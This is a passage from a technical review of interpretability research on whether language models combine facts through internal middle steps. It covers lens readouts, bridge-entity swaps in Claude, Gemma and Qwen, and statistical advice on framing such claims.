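For Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, Greenblatt appended the numbers from 1 to 300 to the question. The numbers contain no information about the answer but give the model more tokens to compute over. Without them, the two-step scores were 17 percent for Opus 4 and 46 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so Greenblatt counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that some reasoning remained hidden, which would make its score too high.

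A model can know two facts and still fail to combine them. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, October 2026) tested open models on chains of facts from Wikidata. It excluded chains in which two non-adjacent entities were directly linked there, or in which a later entity's name appeared in an earlier one's. For each model, it kept only chains whose individual facts the model could state. With reasoning off, versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron correctly combined two facts from memory 37 to 64 percent of the time. The same models scored 100 percent when the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 decoy chains, so the difficulty is mostly in combining facts from memory. Some of the correct answers from memory may still have come from shortcuts, because two names can occur together in text without being linked in Wikidata.

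*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small transformer, trained from scratch on invented facts, whose behaviour may explain the failures. Its training data stated every fact on its own and combined some of them in two-step questions. The model could then answer new two-step questions if the second fact had appeared in combined questions during training, but failed if that fact had appeared only on its own. In the failed cases, the lower layers still produced the bridge entity. The upper layers had apparently learned to turn a finished answer into output, but not to look up that fact from a bridge entity.

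Their test for a middle step is a useful positive control. At layer 5 of 8, they replaced the bridge entity's hidden state with one for the same entity from a different fact. They also replaced the second relation's state with one from another question, in case it already contained the answer. Early in training, the model usually lost the right answer after these replacements. Later in training, it usually kept the answer, and this change coincided with its success on new two-step questions. Likewise, a model that really uses "spider" as a middle step should be able to use a "spider" state taken from a prompt that isn't about webs.

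### A shortcut that needs no co-occurrence

Less obviously, filtering by co-occurrence can miss some shortcuts, as Lin and colleagues show with a very simple model. For each input word, the model stores a fixed score for every possible answer, and it adds up each answer's scores across the words in the question. They trained it on facts of the form a → b and b → c, and also to repeat b when given b. It then answered the two-step question from a to c correctly, although a and c never appeared together in its training data and it has no layers in which a middle step could happen.

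The answer comes from the list for a. Training on b → b and b → c makes the list for b give high scores to both b and c. The list for a only has to give b a high score, but training pushes the model towards solutions in which lists share a pattern, so a's list also raises the score of c slightly. The words for the relations then determine which type of answer scores highest. Suppose that a's list gives 3 to b, 1 to c and 0 to every other final answer. If the words of the two-step question add 6 to all final answers and nothing to b, the totals are 3 for b, 7 for c and 6 for the rest, so the model answers c with no middle step. Without the training on b → b, the shared pattern does not form and the model fails.

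Lin and colleagues found signs of the same thing in pretrained language models. They trained the models further on single facts, then gave them prompts with one relation left out. For example, instead of asking in which city the author of a novel was born, a prompt asked in which city the novel was born. After the training, the models were more likely to name the author's birthplace, mainly on items where they had also learned to answer the full question.

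So a model can form a direct link between two names that never occurred together in its training text. But in the simple model and in several small transformers, the accuracy of such links fell steadily as each subject took part in more relations, from one up to nine. Subjects with many known relations are therefore safer test items. Leaving out the middle relation also gives a simple control. If a model completes "The capital of Dallas is" with "Austin", it may have a direct link, though it could also have inferred the missing relation and gone through Texas.

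### Swapping the bridge entity in Claude

The most direct evidence for a middle step comes from changing it. Replacing "spider" with "ant", which changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6, was one of a larger set of swaps in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Gurnee and colleagues wrote 50 two-step factual prompts and swapped each bridge entity for a randomly chosen one of the same kind. They counted a swap as successful only if the answer that fits the new entity became the model's top choice. This happened in 54 percent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

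A model that relied entirely on direct links from subject to answer would not behave like this. The failures could come from a shortcut, a poor estimate of the direction, or a new entity whose answer the model hasn't stored.

The successes may also be flawed. The J-lens direction for "spider" might contain some of the direction for "8", since the two words often appear close together. Swapping "spider" for "ant" would then also replace some of the "8" direction with the "6" direction, and the model would not need to look up how many legs an ant has.

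Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping one bridge entity for another, swapping one answer for another, and comparing the effects across the layers. Suppose each unit of "spider" contains 0.3 units of "8", and each unit of "ant" contains 0.3 units of "6". A hidden state with 5 units of "spider" and no "ant" then also has 1.5 units of "8". Swapping "spider" for "ant" replaces those 1.5 units of "8" with 1.5 units of "6", and swapping "8" for "6" directly makes the same replacement. If the hidden "8" were responsible for the result, both swaps would start to work at the same depth.

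In successful trials with Sonnet 4.5, swapping the bridge entity took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17 percent of the network's depth. The model therefore seems to use "spider" at a stage when changing "8" would make little difference. This is strong evidence against the smuggled answer as a general explanation, but it comes from one model, and the median doesn't rule out individual prompts where the bridge swap took effect no earlier than the answer swap.

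They also tried finding the bridge entity without relying on the J-lens or any one cue word. For each bridge entity, they averaged the hidden states from prompts that hint at it through different cues and ask different things about it. For China, one prompt might mention pandas and ask for the currency, while another mentions the Great Wall and asks for the capital. Averaging largely removes whatever is specific to one cue or one answer. They then subtracted the average over all bridge entities.

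They split the resulting direction into the best approximation that 25 J-lens directions could give, which covered only about 10 to 15 percent of the direction's variance, and the remainder. The table gives the share of 90 prompts in which each swap produced the new answer.

| Swapped direction | Success |
|---|---|
| J-lens direction for the word | 60% |
| J-lens part of the averaged direction | 61% |
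| Remainder of the averaged direction | 28% |
| Remainder, with the bridge entity's J-lens part held at its original value | 6% |

The last row suggests that even the remainder works mostly by causing later layers to write the bridge entity back in a form the J-lens can read. Since the averaged direction works as well as the word's own J-lens direction, the effect is unlikely to depend on a link between one cue and one answer. But averaging doesn't remove what all the cues have in common. For example, pandas and the Great Wall are both associated with Chinese things in general, including Beijing.

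The same difficulty affects a broader test in the paper, which made identical swaps while Claude answered questions about different properties. Replacing "France" with "China" changed its answers about the capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, rising to 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. The same direction can change the answers to many questions, which is hard to explain if it carries the answer to only one. But a direction that represents everything associated with China could also change all of these answers.

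### "Frenchness" plus "capital"

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public review that Anthropic requested, the reviewer takes this possibility seriously and considers a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne. On the rival account, "champagne" brings up a general "Frenchness", "capital" brings up capital cities, and the model adds the two to get "Paris", without identifying France and then looking up its capital. The table at the start of this section shows this sum.

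In symbols, let F stand for Frenchness and C for Chineseness. The account says that the directions for the words are roughly

France = F + country, Paris = F + capital

China = C + country, Beijing = C + capital

The shared parts cancel when we subtract, so

China − France = C − F = Beijing − Paris

Both swaps would then push the hidden state in the same direction. If F, C and the two type directions are perpendicular and of equal length, both swaps also move it by the same amount, whether or not the state already contains "capital". Swapping France for China should therefore work just as well as swapping Paris for Beijing at every layer.

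The reviewer considers the account unlikely for Claude because this prediction fails in that model. In the layers between the bridge entity and the answer, swapping the bridge entity worked much better than swapping the answer. This result also counts against the simpler idea that "France" and "Paris" just have similar directions. The argument seems sound if the gap is large, since real directions would fit these equations only roughly.

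The reviewer's own replication had a different result. With two junior researchers, the reviewer estimated a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 stretches of text and wrote new two-step questions that the model could answer. Swapping the bridge entity had a weak effect, which at first looked like a success. But when they compared it with swapping the answer, the answer swap "turned out to strictly dominate". By the test the reviewer applied to Claude, Qwen's results show no sign of a separate middle step on these questions.

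The review's explanation is that the questions were too easy. They included pairs like France and Paris, whose directions may well be related in the way the equations describe. This is plausible, but it means accepting the Frenchness account for those questions in Qwen. That account would also apply to many published examples, because this research so often uses countries and capitals.

The small number of texts probably didn't cause the failure, since the original paper found that a J-lens from ten texts was almost as good as one from a thousand. Using a weaker model might have caused it. The replication also failed on rhyming couplets and arithmetic, which the reviewer attributes to possible mistakes or to Qwen's abilities, but it succeeded on multilingual prompts. A J-lens that finds few middle steps in Qwen would make the bridge swaps look weak even if the model used such steps.

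Some questions are better than others for separating a chain from a sum. "8" is less closely associated with spiders than "Paris" is with France, because 8 is also the number of arms on an octopus, the atomic number of oxygen and the answer to many other questions. Greenblatt's question about Tesla is better still, because neither 86 nor radon has any obvious connection with Tesla. None of the studies described here compares bridge swaps with answer swaps on questions like the Tesla one.

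One of Claude's results is also hard to explain as a sum of country and capital. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", it planned to end the next line with "fight" and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." Replacing the planned word with "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too. The reviewer finds this persuasive evidence that the model uses the planned word to choose the words leading up to it. It is weaker evidence about facts, and the couplets are among the tests that failed in Qwen.

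### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Anthropic researchers reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku answers the Dallas question by representing "Texas" internally as a middle step, and that replacing this representation with California's changes the answer to Sacramento. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu looked for the same kind of middle step in Gemma-3-4B-it, an open Google model with 34 layers. They used 46 questions about American cities, where the bridge entity is a state, and 51 about cities elsewhere, where it is a country.

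Most of the model's wrong answers were either the middle step, such as "Florida" for the question about Tampa and "Switzerland" for the one about Zurich, or the city itself. The results below are for questions the model answered correctly.

| Measure | American cities | World cities |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 25 of 46 | 30 of 51 |
| First layer where the J-lens shows the bridge entity at the city's name | 7 | 15 |
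| The same with the logit lens | 22 | 24 |
| Order at the last token (J-lens) | State before capital in 92% | Capital no later than country in 77% |
| Success of swapping the bridge entity at the city's name | 92% | 98% |
| Success of swapping the city at its own name | 65% | 85% |
| Success of swapping the bridge entity at the last token | At most 8% | At most 22% |

The layer numbers are medians, and a word counts as shown when it is among the lens's top five. On the Dallas question, the J-lens had "Texas" in its top five at the word "Dallas" from layer 6, while the top word was still "Dallas".

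As a negative control, Zahedi and colleagues checked whether the lenses showed a wrong state taken from another question, such as California for Dallas. The wrong state never entered either lens's top five at the city's name, and at the last token it did so for at most 16 percent of American questions at any layer. So the J-lens isn't just showing any state when the question calls for one. But this control, like shuffling answers among questions, can't rule out association.

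The swaps give better evidence. Replacing "Texas" with "California" at "Dallas" in layer 21 made the model answer "Sacramento". Such swaps succeeded in 92 percent of 40 pairs (95 percent confidence interval 82 to 100 percent). For world cities, the best layer was 18 and the interval was 92 to 100 percent. The swaps worked about as often as copying the whole hidden state from a question about a city in the other state, while random edits never worked. The same swap with directions from the logit lens succeeded in only 38 and 25 percent of pairs, so a researcher with only that lens would have badly underestimated the role of the bridge entity.

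These swaps removed the old word's component and added four times as much of the new one, whereas the swaps in Claude exchanged equal amounts. *MicroLens* reports no check on a fact the edit shouldn't change, such as the capital of another state mentioned in the same prompt. It also doesn't compare the state swap with a swap of "Austin" for "Sacramento" at the same place. The result rules out a pure shortcut from city to capital for most of these questions, but without these checks, a general association with Texas could still explain it.

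Swapping the state also worked better than swapping the city. Zahedi and colleagues conclude that later layers read the state, not the city, from the city's hidden state. This fits a two-step chain, but the model may already have worked out the state by the middle layers, in which case swapping the city there would come too late.

### Where the bridge entity matters

On the Dallas question, "Texas" was readable at the city's name and, from layer 23, at the last token. To find out which position affected the answer, Zahedi and colleagues copied whole hidden states from the matching question about Oakland. Copying the state at the city's name changed the answer up to layer 24 and had no effect from layer 25. Copying the state at the last token did the reverse. Information that determines the answer therefore moves from the city to the last token at about layer 25.

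Swapping "Texas" for "California" only at the last token rarely gave the new capital, even though "Texas" topped the J-lens's list there at layer 25. On the Dallas question, the model said "California" instead of "Sacramento". Most likely, the model had already used the state at the city's name, and the copy at the last token plays no further part. "Copied, Mixed or Computed?" found much the same in Qwen2.5-7B, where the country mattered at the city's name but not at the last token.

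In late layers, however, the J-lens direction for a word is close to the direction that makes the model output that word. The swap at the last token can therefore push "California" into the output, which would hide any effect on the choice of capital. The whole-state patches in Qwen don't have this problem and support the same conclusion, so it is probably right.

The answer can also be readable before the model writes out a middle step. In another experiment, Gemma answered questions with written reasoning, and some of the questions combined two facts. One asked for the capital of the country that contains the Sydney Opera House. The J-lens ranked "Canberra" first at the question mark, before Gemma had written "Australia". Across 44 two-fact questions that Gemma answered correctly, the J-lens ranked the right answer first in 43 percent before Gemma wrote any reasoning, compared with at most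 5 percent for a wrong answer of the same type. The experiment included no edits, so it does not show how the model reached those early answers or whether it later used them.

### What the order of layers can show

Layer order is weak evidence of a middle step, although people often argue for one because the bridge entity becomes readable at an earlier layer than the answer. For the world cities in the *MicroLens* table, the capital appeared at the last token at the same layer as the country or earlier in 77 percent of questions, as one would expect from a memorised link between city and capital. Yet swapping the country at the city's name changed the answer in 98 percent of pairs. The order at the last token was misleading because the model had used the country at the city's name.

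Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, studied the order in longer chains. They took questions of two to four steps that GPT-J and Llama 3 8B answered correctly, along with every single fact involved. To decode a hidden state, they used Patchscopes, which inserts it into a second prompt and lets the model continue. These are the average first layers at which an item became readable in Llama 3 8B:

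| Steps in the question | First bridge entity, at the subject | First bridge entity, at the last token | Answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 11.8 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 17.8 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 19.4 | 4.2 |

Liu and colleagues compare the layer where the bridge entity appears at the subject with the layer where the answer appears at the last token. In two-step questions the bridge entity comes first, as expected (layer 4.6, against 10.1 for the answer), while in four-step questions the answer comes first (layer 4.2, against 5.6 for the bridge entity). They call this reversal layer-order inversion and argue that it contradicts the idea that a model completes one step after another. But the result depends on which positions we compare. If we read both at the last token, the answer comes before the bridge entity even in two-step questions, as it did for the world cities.

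Their explanation is that the model recalls likely answers at the last token from the wording of the whole question, while it is still working through the chain elsewhere. To test whether this recall matters, they replaced individual hidden states with ones from a run with noise added to the subject. In GPT-J, replacing states at the last few tokens in early layers lowered the probability of the right answer more than replacing those at the subject did, and the effect grew with the number of steps. In Llama 3 8B, the subject mattered much more. GPT-J, the weaker model, seems to have relied more on something like an educated guess from the question's wording.

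False matches can easily skew the average first layer. Patchscopes can produce a word merely because the second prompt makes it likely, and this happens most often in early layers. A single early match then counts as the first layer, even if the word disappears again. Liu and colleagues filtered out suspicious matches, and the reversal for four-step questions in Llama 3 8B remained. But the filters can't distinguish recall of the right answer from a lucky guess at a common one.

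Neither order shows whether the model used a chain. If the bridge entity appears first, association may have raised it quickly while a direct link took longer to produce the answer. If the answer appears first, the model may have guessed early and then confirmed the guess through a chain, or it may hold the bridge entity at another token or in a form that the lens can't read. A chain requires the bridge entity to *affect* the computation before the answer exists. Only interventions at different depths can test this, as the comparison of bridge swaps and answer swaps did in Claude.

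Arithmetic is the clearest case of readings and interventions agreeing. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which has intermediate results of 21 and 42. At the last token, 21 reached the top of the J-lens's list at about 71 percent of the network's depth, 42 followed about 8 percent later, and the answer, 49, came first only in the final layers. In activation patching, the same depths mattered for the calculation. A memorised link is unlikely here, because few texts can contain this particular sum and 21 has no general association with 49. The reviewer considers this result one of the paper's strongest, but notes that the paper shows only a sample of layers, so the stages may be less distinct than they look.

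## Which results count for or against knowledge retrieval

Few results are as clear as those for that arithmetic sum. More often a model passes one test and fails another, or the readout is uninformative. The meaning of such a result depends on the predictions drawn from each explanation before the test.

### What each explanation predicts

The table gives predictions for the spider prompt under retrieval and four rival explanations, each in its simplest form. It omits copying because neither "spider" nor "8" is in the prompt.

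- Cue word: "webs" raises "8" whatever the question asks.
- Sum: "webs" raises everything to do with spiders, "legs" raises leg counts, and "8" gets both.
- Common answer: "8" is the model's usual answer to questions about legs.
- Direct link: the model has memorised "8" for this wording.

A dagger (†) marks a result that retrieval could also produce, so that test can't decide between the two.

| Test | Retrieval | Cue word | Sum | Common answer | Direct link |
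|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed subject: the animal that gets caught in webs | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6 or 8 † |
| Changed relation: wings | 0 | 8 | 0 or 2 † | 2 | 0 or 8 † |
| Removed subject: just "the animal" | "8" falls | "8" falls † | "8" falls † | "8" stays | "8" falls † |
| Misleading cue: "Ant?" in front | 8 | Moves towards 6 | Moves towards 6 | 8 † | 8 † |
| Bridge swap: "spider" to "ant" | 6 | 8 | 6 † | 8 | 8 |
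| Answer swap: "8" to "6" | 6 | 6 † | 6 † | 6 † | 6 † |
| Does the bridge swap work in earlier layers than the answer swap? | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The answer swap alone is not evidence for or against knowledge retrieval, because a late enough edit will make any model that is about to output "8" output "6" instead. It is useful only when compared with the bridge swap. Removing the subject rules out only the possibility that the model outputs "8" because it is a common answer.

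In principle, two tests are enough. Changing the subject distinguishes retrieval from every alternative except a direct link, and the bridge swap then rules out the direct link. In practice, the last row is worth the extra work because "caught" might suggest a fly by association, so a sum of word associations could also produce "6" on the changed-subject prompt.

Some models will not fit any column. For example, a model might answer "8" when asked how many legs the animal that gets caught in webs has, but its bridge swap might still work early. Such a model probably gets "spider" by association and retrieves only the number of legs.

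### How far one result should shift belief

A result favours retrieval to the extent that it is more probable under retrieval than under its rival. In odds form, Bayes' rule says

odds after = odds before × P(result | retrieval) / P(result | association)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. These probabilities are invented, and each row starts from even odds:

| Result | If retrieval | If association | Ratio | Probability of retrieval afterwards |
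|---|---|---|---|---|
| "8" is readable on the original prompt | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 55% |
| The reading changes to "6" for the new subject | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 89% |
| The reading does not change to "6" | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 18% |
| It changes, using a lens that misses half of all answers | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 | 89% |
| It does not change, using the same poor lens | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 39% |

The correct reading is very weak evidence for retrieval because association would probably have produced it too. The changed reading is much stronger evidence because association rarely produces it. Failures need more careful interpretation than successes, as the last two rows show. A poor lens halves the chance of a success under both explanations, so a success is still as strong evidence for retrieval as before, but a failure is now only weak evidence against it.

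It is tempting to run five versions of the changed-subject prompt and multiply 8 by itself five times, for odds of more than 30,000 to 1. This is wrong unless the versions fail independently. The correct rule for two results is

ratio for A and B = ratio for A × ratio for B given A

Suppose the association-driven models that pass do so because "caught" suggests a fly. They will then pass almost any version containing "caught". If a model that passed the first version passes the second with probability 0.95 under retrieval and 0.90 under association, the second pass has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06 in favor of retrieval. The two passes together have a ratio of about 8.4, instead of the 64 they would have if they were independent. A bridge swap would add more evidence because it is prone to different errors. Agreement between the logit lens, tuned lens and J-lens is also weaker evidence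 than it seems, because all three read the same hidden state through the same output matrix.

### When a lens finds nothing

*MechLens* (Gao, 2026) provides evidence on how often a lens may miss something the model knows. Gao applied the logit lens to Qwen2.5-7B on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. For 702 questions, or 85.9 percent, the first token of the correct answer never entered the top ten at any intermediate layer. The figure was 85.7 percent with a tuned lens and 64.7 percent when the list was extended to the top hundred. Gao concludes that factual knowledge stays implicit until it "crystallizes" in the final layers.

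However, the 85.9 percent covers every question, and the model picked the right option on only about 22 percent of them, so the figure doesn't measure how often the lens missed facts the model knew. It also combines answers that appeared only at the last layer with answers that never appeared. Many TruthfulQA answers are whole sentences that could begin in several ways, so the first token of one version is a poor target. A fairer figure would use short answers that the model gets right.

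Gao's control task was to judge whether a text is positive or negative. The rate of late or missing answers fell to 0.5 percent in Qwen and 2.0 percent in Mistral, so the logit lens can find answers in the middle layers of those models. The rate was 49.5 percent in Llama and 100 percent in Pythia and Gemma. Gao excluded Pythia and Gemma from the comparison because they could not do the task without examples, but their scores show that this measure does not distinguish a model that lacks the answer from one whose answer appears late.

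The rate for facts also varied too much to support a general rule. It was 93.4 percent in Pythia-6.9B, 27.1 percent in Mistral-7B, and 37.3 percent in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B.

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) found that whether a right answer counts as present in a model's layers often depends on the method used to read them. They tested eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions where the model gave a wrong first word a higher score than the right one. They counted the right answer as readable if its best score in the middle layers beat those of up to eight answers to other questions of the same type. It was readable in 23 to 42 percent of failures with the logit lens, 33 to 43 percent with a tuned lens and 27 to 31 percent with a trained probe, compared with 10 to 15 percent for a probe trained on randomly chosen answers. All three methods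 agreed on only 10 to 16 percent of failures. The test also doesn't rule out word association, since the right answer could beat the others because it often occurs with words in the question.

A stronger method can find some answers that a lens misses. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, computed the average difference between hidden states with and without worked examples of a task, then added it to the hidden state on a new prompt. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, this made the model do the task even though the logit lens had not found the answers at any layer. A small neural network probe found them in five of those ten.

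That probe ranked the right colour for an object in its top ten 82 to 88 percent of the time across all six models, but a copy trained on shuffled labels scored 88 to 99 percent. The probe's scores therefore don't show that it read object colours from the models, because there are so few colour words that it could do well while ignoring the object.

Nadaf's most striking case is not clear-cut. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the difference produced the right capital 88 percent of the time, while the logit lens ranked it in the top ten for at most 5.6 percent of unedited prompts. That maximum came at the last layer, where the logit lens gives the model's own output. The low reading there was accurate, because the unedited model was not going to name the capital.

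The token position at which a reading is taken also matters. In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026), probes recovered a count almost perfectly from the states at the counted items, even though the model then gave the wrong number. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) says that a concept with no single token, such as a goal, is harder to read with any lens.

A blank J-lens readout may be normal for one-step facts. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, removing the strongest J-lens directions left Claude's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, almost unchanged. Its score on TriviaQA, where it has to produce the answer, fell well below that of a smaller unedited model. Producing a fact therefore seems to depend much more on what the J-lens can read than recognising one among options does.

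### When a contrasting prompt fails

If the readout still shows "8" for the animal that gets caught in webs, simple checks distinguish three possible explanations. The model may depend on association, it may lack a fact the new question needs, or the lens may be unable to show "6" at that position.

| Check | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|
| Ask which animals get caught in webs, and separately how many legs a fly has | The model lacks one of the facts |
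| Decode the layers for "The number of legs on a fly is" | The lens can't show "6" in such prompts |
| Compare the readout with the model's actual answer to the changed question | If the answer is "6", the lens missed it or the researcher read the wrong place |

If the model passes all three and still answers "8", the best explanation is that it relies on association, although it could instead be having trouble combining two facts.

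Asking a model to state a fact can underestimate what it knows. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) gave six models definitions of words they had failed to name and asked them to choose the right word from four options. The wrong options were a word with similar spelling, one with an overlapping definition and a random word of similar frequency. The models chose correctly 88.7 percent of the time in English, compared with 24.0 percent by chance. This is a fairly good check against loose association with the topic, which would also favour the word with an overlapping definition. A model that fails to state a fact but picks it from such a list probably has some knowledge of it, though it hasn't shown that it can retrieve the fact unaided.

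If a model strongly prefers one answer, its answers can also hide a distinction it makes correctly. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small model to verify 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them false. The model said yes to every one, yet the gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" ranked a true conclusion above a false one 89 percent of the time. Probes scored 0.90 even when the false conclusions used exactly the same words as the true ones. The difference between contrasts, C, would usually reveal this distinction.

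To show that association caused a wrong answer, the experiment also needs a condition without the association. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) used one from memory research. Each model was given a list of words and asked whether a certain word was in it. In the test lists, the word was absent but closely related to the others, as "sleep" is to "bed" and "rest". In the negative controls it was absent and unrelated, and in the positive controls it was present.

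With only the recurrent part of their memory available, four models wrongly answered yes to 45 to 99 percent of the related words. Three of them answered yes to at most 10 percent of the unrelated words, so the relation between the words caused most of their errors. The fourth, Falcon-H1-7B, answered yes to 18 percent of the unrelated words. With only the attention part available, Falcon-H1-7B answered yes to more than 55 percent of both the related and the unrelated words, which suggests a general bias toward yes.

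A swap may fail for reasons that do not count against retrieval. When Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one concept for another in 192 trials, the failures clustered where the J-lens direction for the original concept had been weak before the edit. Number words were the weakest. Claude may handle small numbers outside the part of its hidden states that the J-lens reads, or its working representation of "eight" may differ from the direction for the word "eight". Measuring how strong the original concept is before the edit would show which failures are informative.

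### Thresholds, layers and intervals

A researcher who chooses the layer after seeing the results can find an effect in noise. With 28 layers and a 5 percent false-alarm rate at each, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 76 percent if the layers were independent. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5 percent.

Researchers should choose the layer, edit strength and rank cutoff on one half of the facts, record those choices, and test them once on the other half. All wordings of a fact should stay in the same half, because results can otherwise depend on the particular prompts. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes earlier work in which the circuit found for a behaviour changed markedly when the prompts were reworded. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) recommends redrawing the test items at random at least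 100 times and reporting how much the circuit varies.

Intervals should reflect the number of independent facts, not the number of layers, tokens or rewordings. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a simple formula for any score between 0 and 1. For n items and an error rate δ, the true average lies within

√(log(2/δ) / (2n))

of the measured one with probability at least 1 − δ. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 70 percent success on 50 two-step prompts, counting each prompt once, then has a margin of 19 points at δ = 0.05. The Wilson interval, a tighter method for results that are either successes or failures, gives 56 to 81 percent. For Haiku 4.5's 54 percent it gives 40 to 67 percent. The overlap means that these figures alone don't clearly show a difference between the models.

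These intervals assume that the researcher fixed n in advance. Many researchers instead check as data come in and stop when the results look convincing. Asiaee allows for this by replacing δ with 6δ/(π²n²), which widens the margin for 50 items from 19 to 35 points. A method that adapts to the observed variation needs far fewer runs. It took 102 runs instead of 1,875 to establish that one circuit in GPT-2 Small restored at least 90 percent of the original behaviour.

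When two methods are tested on the same prompts, only the prompts on which their results differ help to decide between them. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, the J-lens found the truth in 25 of 29 cases and the logit lens in 21. All four differences favoured the J-lens. If each difference were equally likely to favour either lens, all four would favour the same one an eighth of the time, so the p-value was 0.125. Reaching the usual threshold of 0.05 would have taken at least six differences, all favouring the same lens.

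A claim of no effect needs an upper bound on its size, because a small experiment can miss an effect. The researcher first decides how large an effect would matter, then shows that the whole confidence interval lies below that limit, as Shalev Merin did with a limit of 2 percentage points. If a swap changes none of 20 answers, the true rate of change could be as high as 14 percent, using a one-sided 95 percent bound. Lowering that bound to less than 2 percent takes 149 swaps with no changes.

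An uncertainty interval can't correct a test that measures the wrong thing. Asiaee stresses that these methods deal with estimation, and that establishing whether the explanation captures the real causal structure is a separate problem. Results also depend on the strength of the edit. A simplified version of an image classifier agreed with the original 99 percent of the time when each unit had a one-in-ten chance of being swapped, but only 69 percent of the time when the chance was one in two. Reports of swap results should therefore include the strength of the edit and the layers it covered.

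### When association and retrieval both contribute

On easy questions both processes probably push towards the same answer. Stating how much each contributes as a percentage is often misleading. The invented numbers below give D, the log-probability of "8" minus that of "6", for questions with and without the word "webs". The eight-legged animal is a spider in one column and a scorpion in the other.

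| Animal in the question | With "webs" | Without "webs" |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-legged | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Six-legged | −1.0 | −1.8 |

D rises by 4.8 from the bottom right to the top left. Changing the animal adds 4.0 with "webs" present and 3.0 without it. Adding "webs" contributes 1.8 for the eight-legged animal and 0.8 for the six-legged one. The animal therefore accounts for 63 percent of the rise if it is changed first and 83 percent if "webs" is added first. The order matters because the two changes interact, and the 1.0 due to the interaction belongs to neither change alone.

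*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same condition to parts of a hidden state. It splits the state into a part that the J-lens can express and a remainder, and treats their effects as shares of the total only if the interaction between them is zero. In one test, swapping the J-lens part left the measured behaviour at 45 to 47 percent, close to its normal level of 46.7 percent. Swapping the remainder lowered it to 0, as did swapping the whole state, so the J-lens part seems to have contributed almost nothing.

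Each word's score at the output is a sum, so it can be split exactly. Ruscio and Thompson divided it into the part from the average hidden state over all questions and the part specific to the question. The average part, which tends to be higher for common words, was higher for the wrong answer than for the right one in 67 to 82 percent of failures. When they removed the direction linked to word frequency, however, the right first word came top in only 2 to 5 percent of failures, so a contribution that often favours the wrong answer can still be too small to decide many answers.

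A study of mixed causes should report the value of D in every cell, the interaction and the range of shares. It should also show how results vary across items, because an average can hide a mixture of recalled and guessed answers. Even then, the share for "webs" covers only that word. "Scorpion" and "fly" are also associated with leg counts, so the animal's share is only an upper limit on retrieval.

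### Wording a claim

Researchers claiming knowledge retrieval should specify the model, layers, token position and type of fact, because results vary with each of these. In BERT, for example, results differed between capitals and occupations.

The statements below describe invented results for a hypothetical 32-layer model, M, on 200 questions like the one about Dallas. Each statement is as strong as its evidence allows.

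| Evidence | Wording |
|---|---|
| A correct reading | At the city's name in layer 12, the J-lens had the right state in its top five words for 170 of 200 questions about US state capitals. |
| A reading that beats the baselines | A state from another question appeared there for only 8 of the 200. The city's name makes the right state readable, through a stored fact or an association. |
| A reading that changes correctly | At the last token in layer 28, the readout changed from the capital to the largest city in 150 of 200 pairs when the question did. Association with the city's name alone does not explain this. |
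| A successful bridge swap with its controls | M uses the state at the city's name, in layers 10 to 18, to choose the capital. How the state got there remains open. |
| All of the above, plus changed-subject prompts that keep the cue words, and a bridge swap that works earlier than the answer swap | For most of the US state capitals tested, M retrieves the state at the city's name and then uses it to retrieve the capital. |
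| No reading | The logit lens did not show the capital at the last token before layer 27. M may represent it earlier in a form this lens cannot read. |
| No effect, within a bound | Swapping the state at the last token in layers 12 to 20 changed none of 200 answers. The true rate for such questions is probably below 1.5 percent. |
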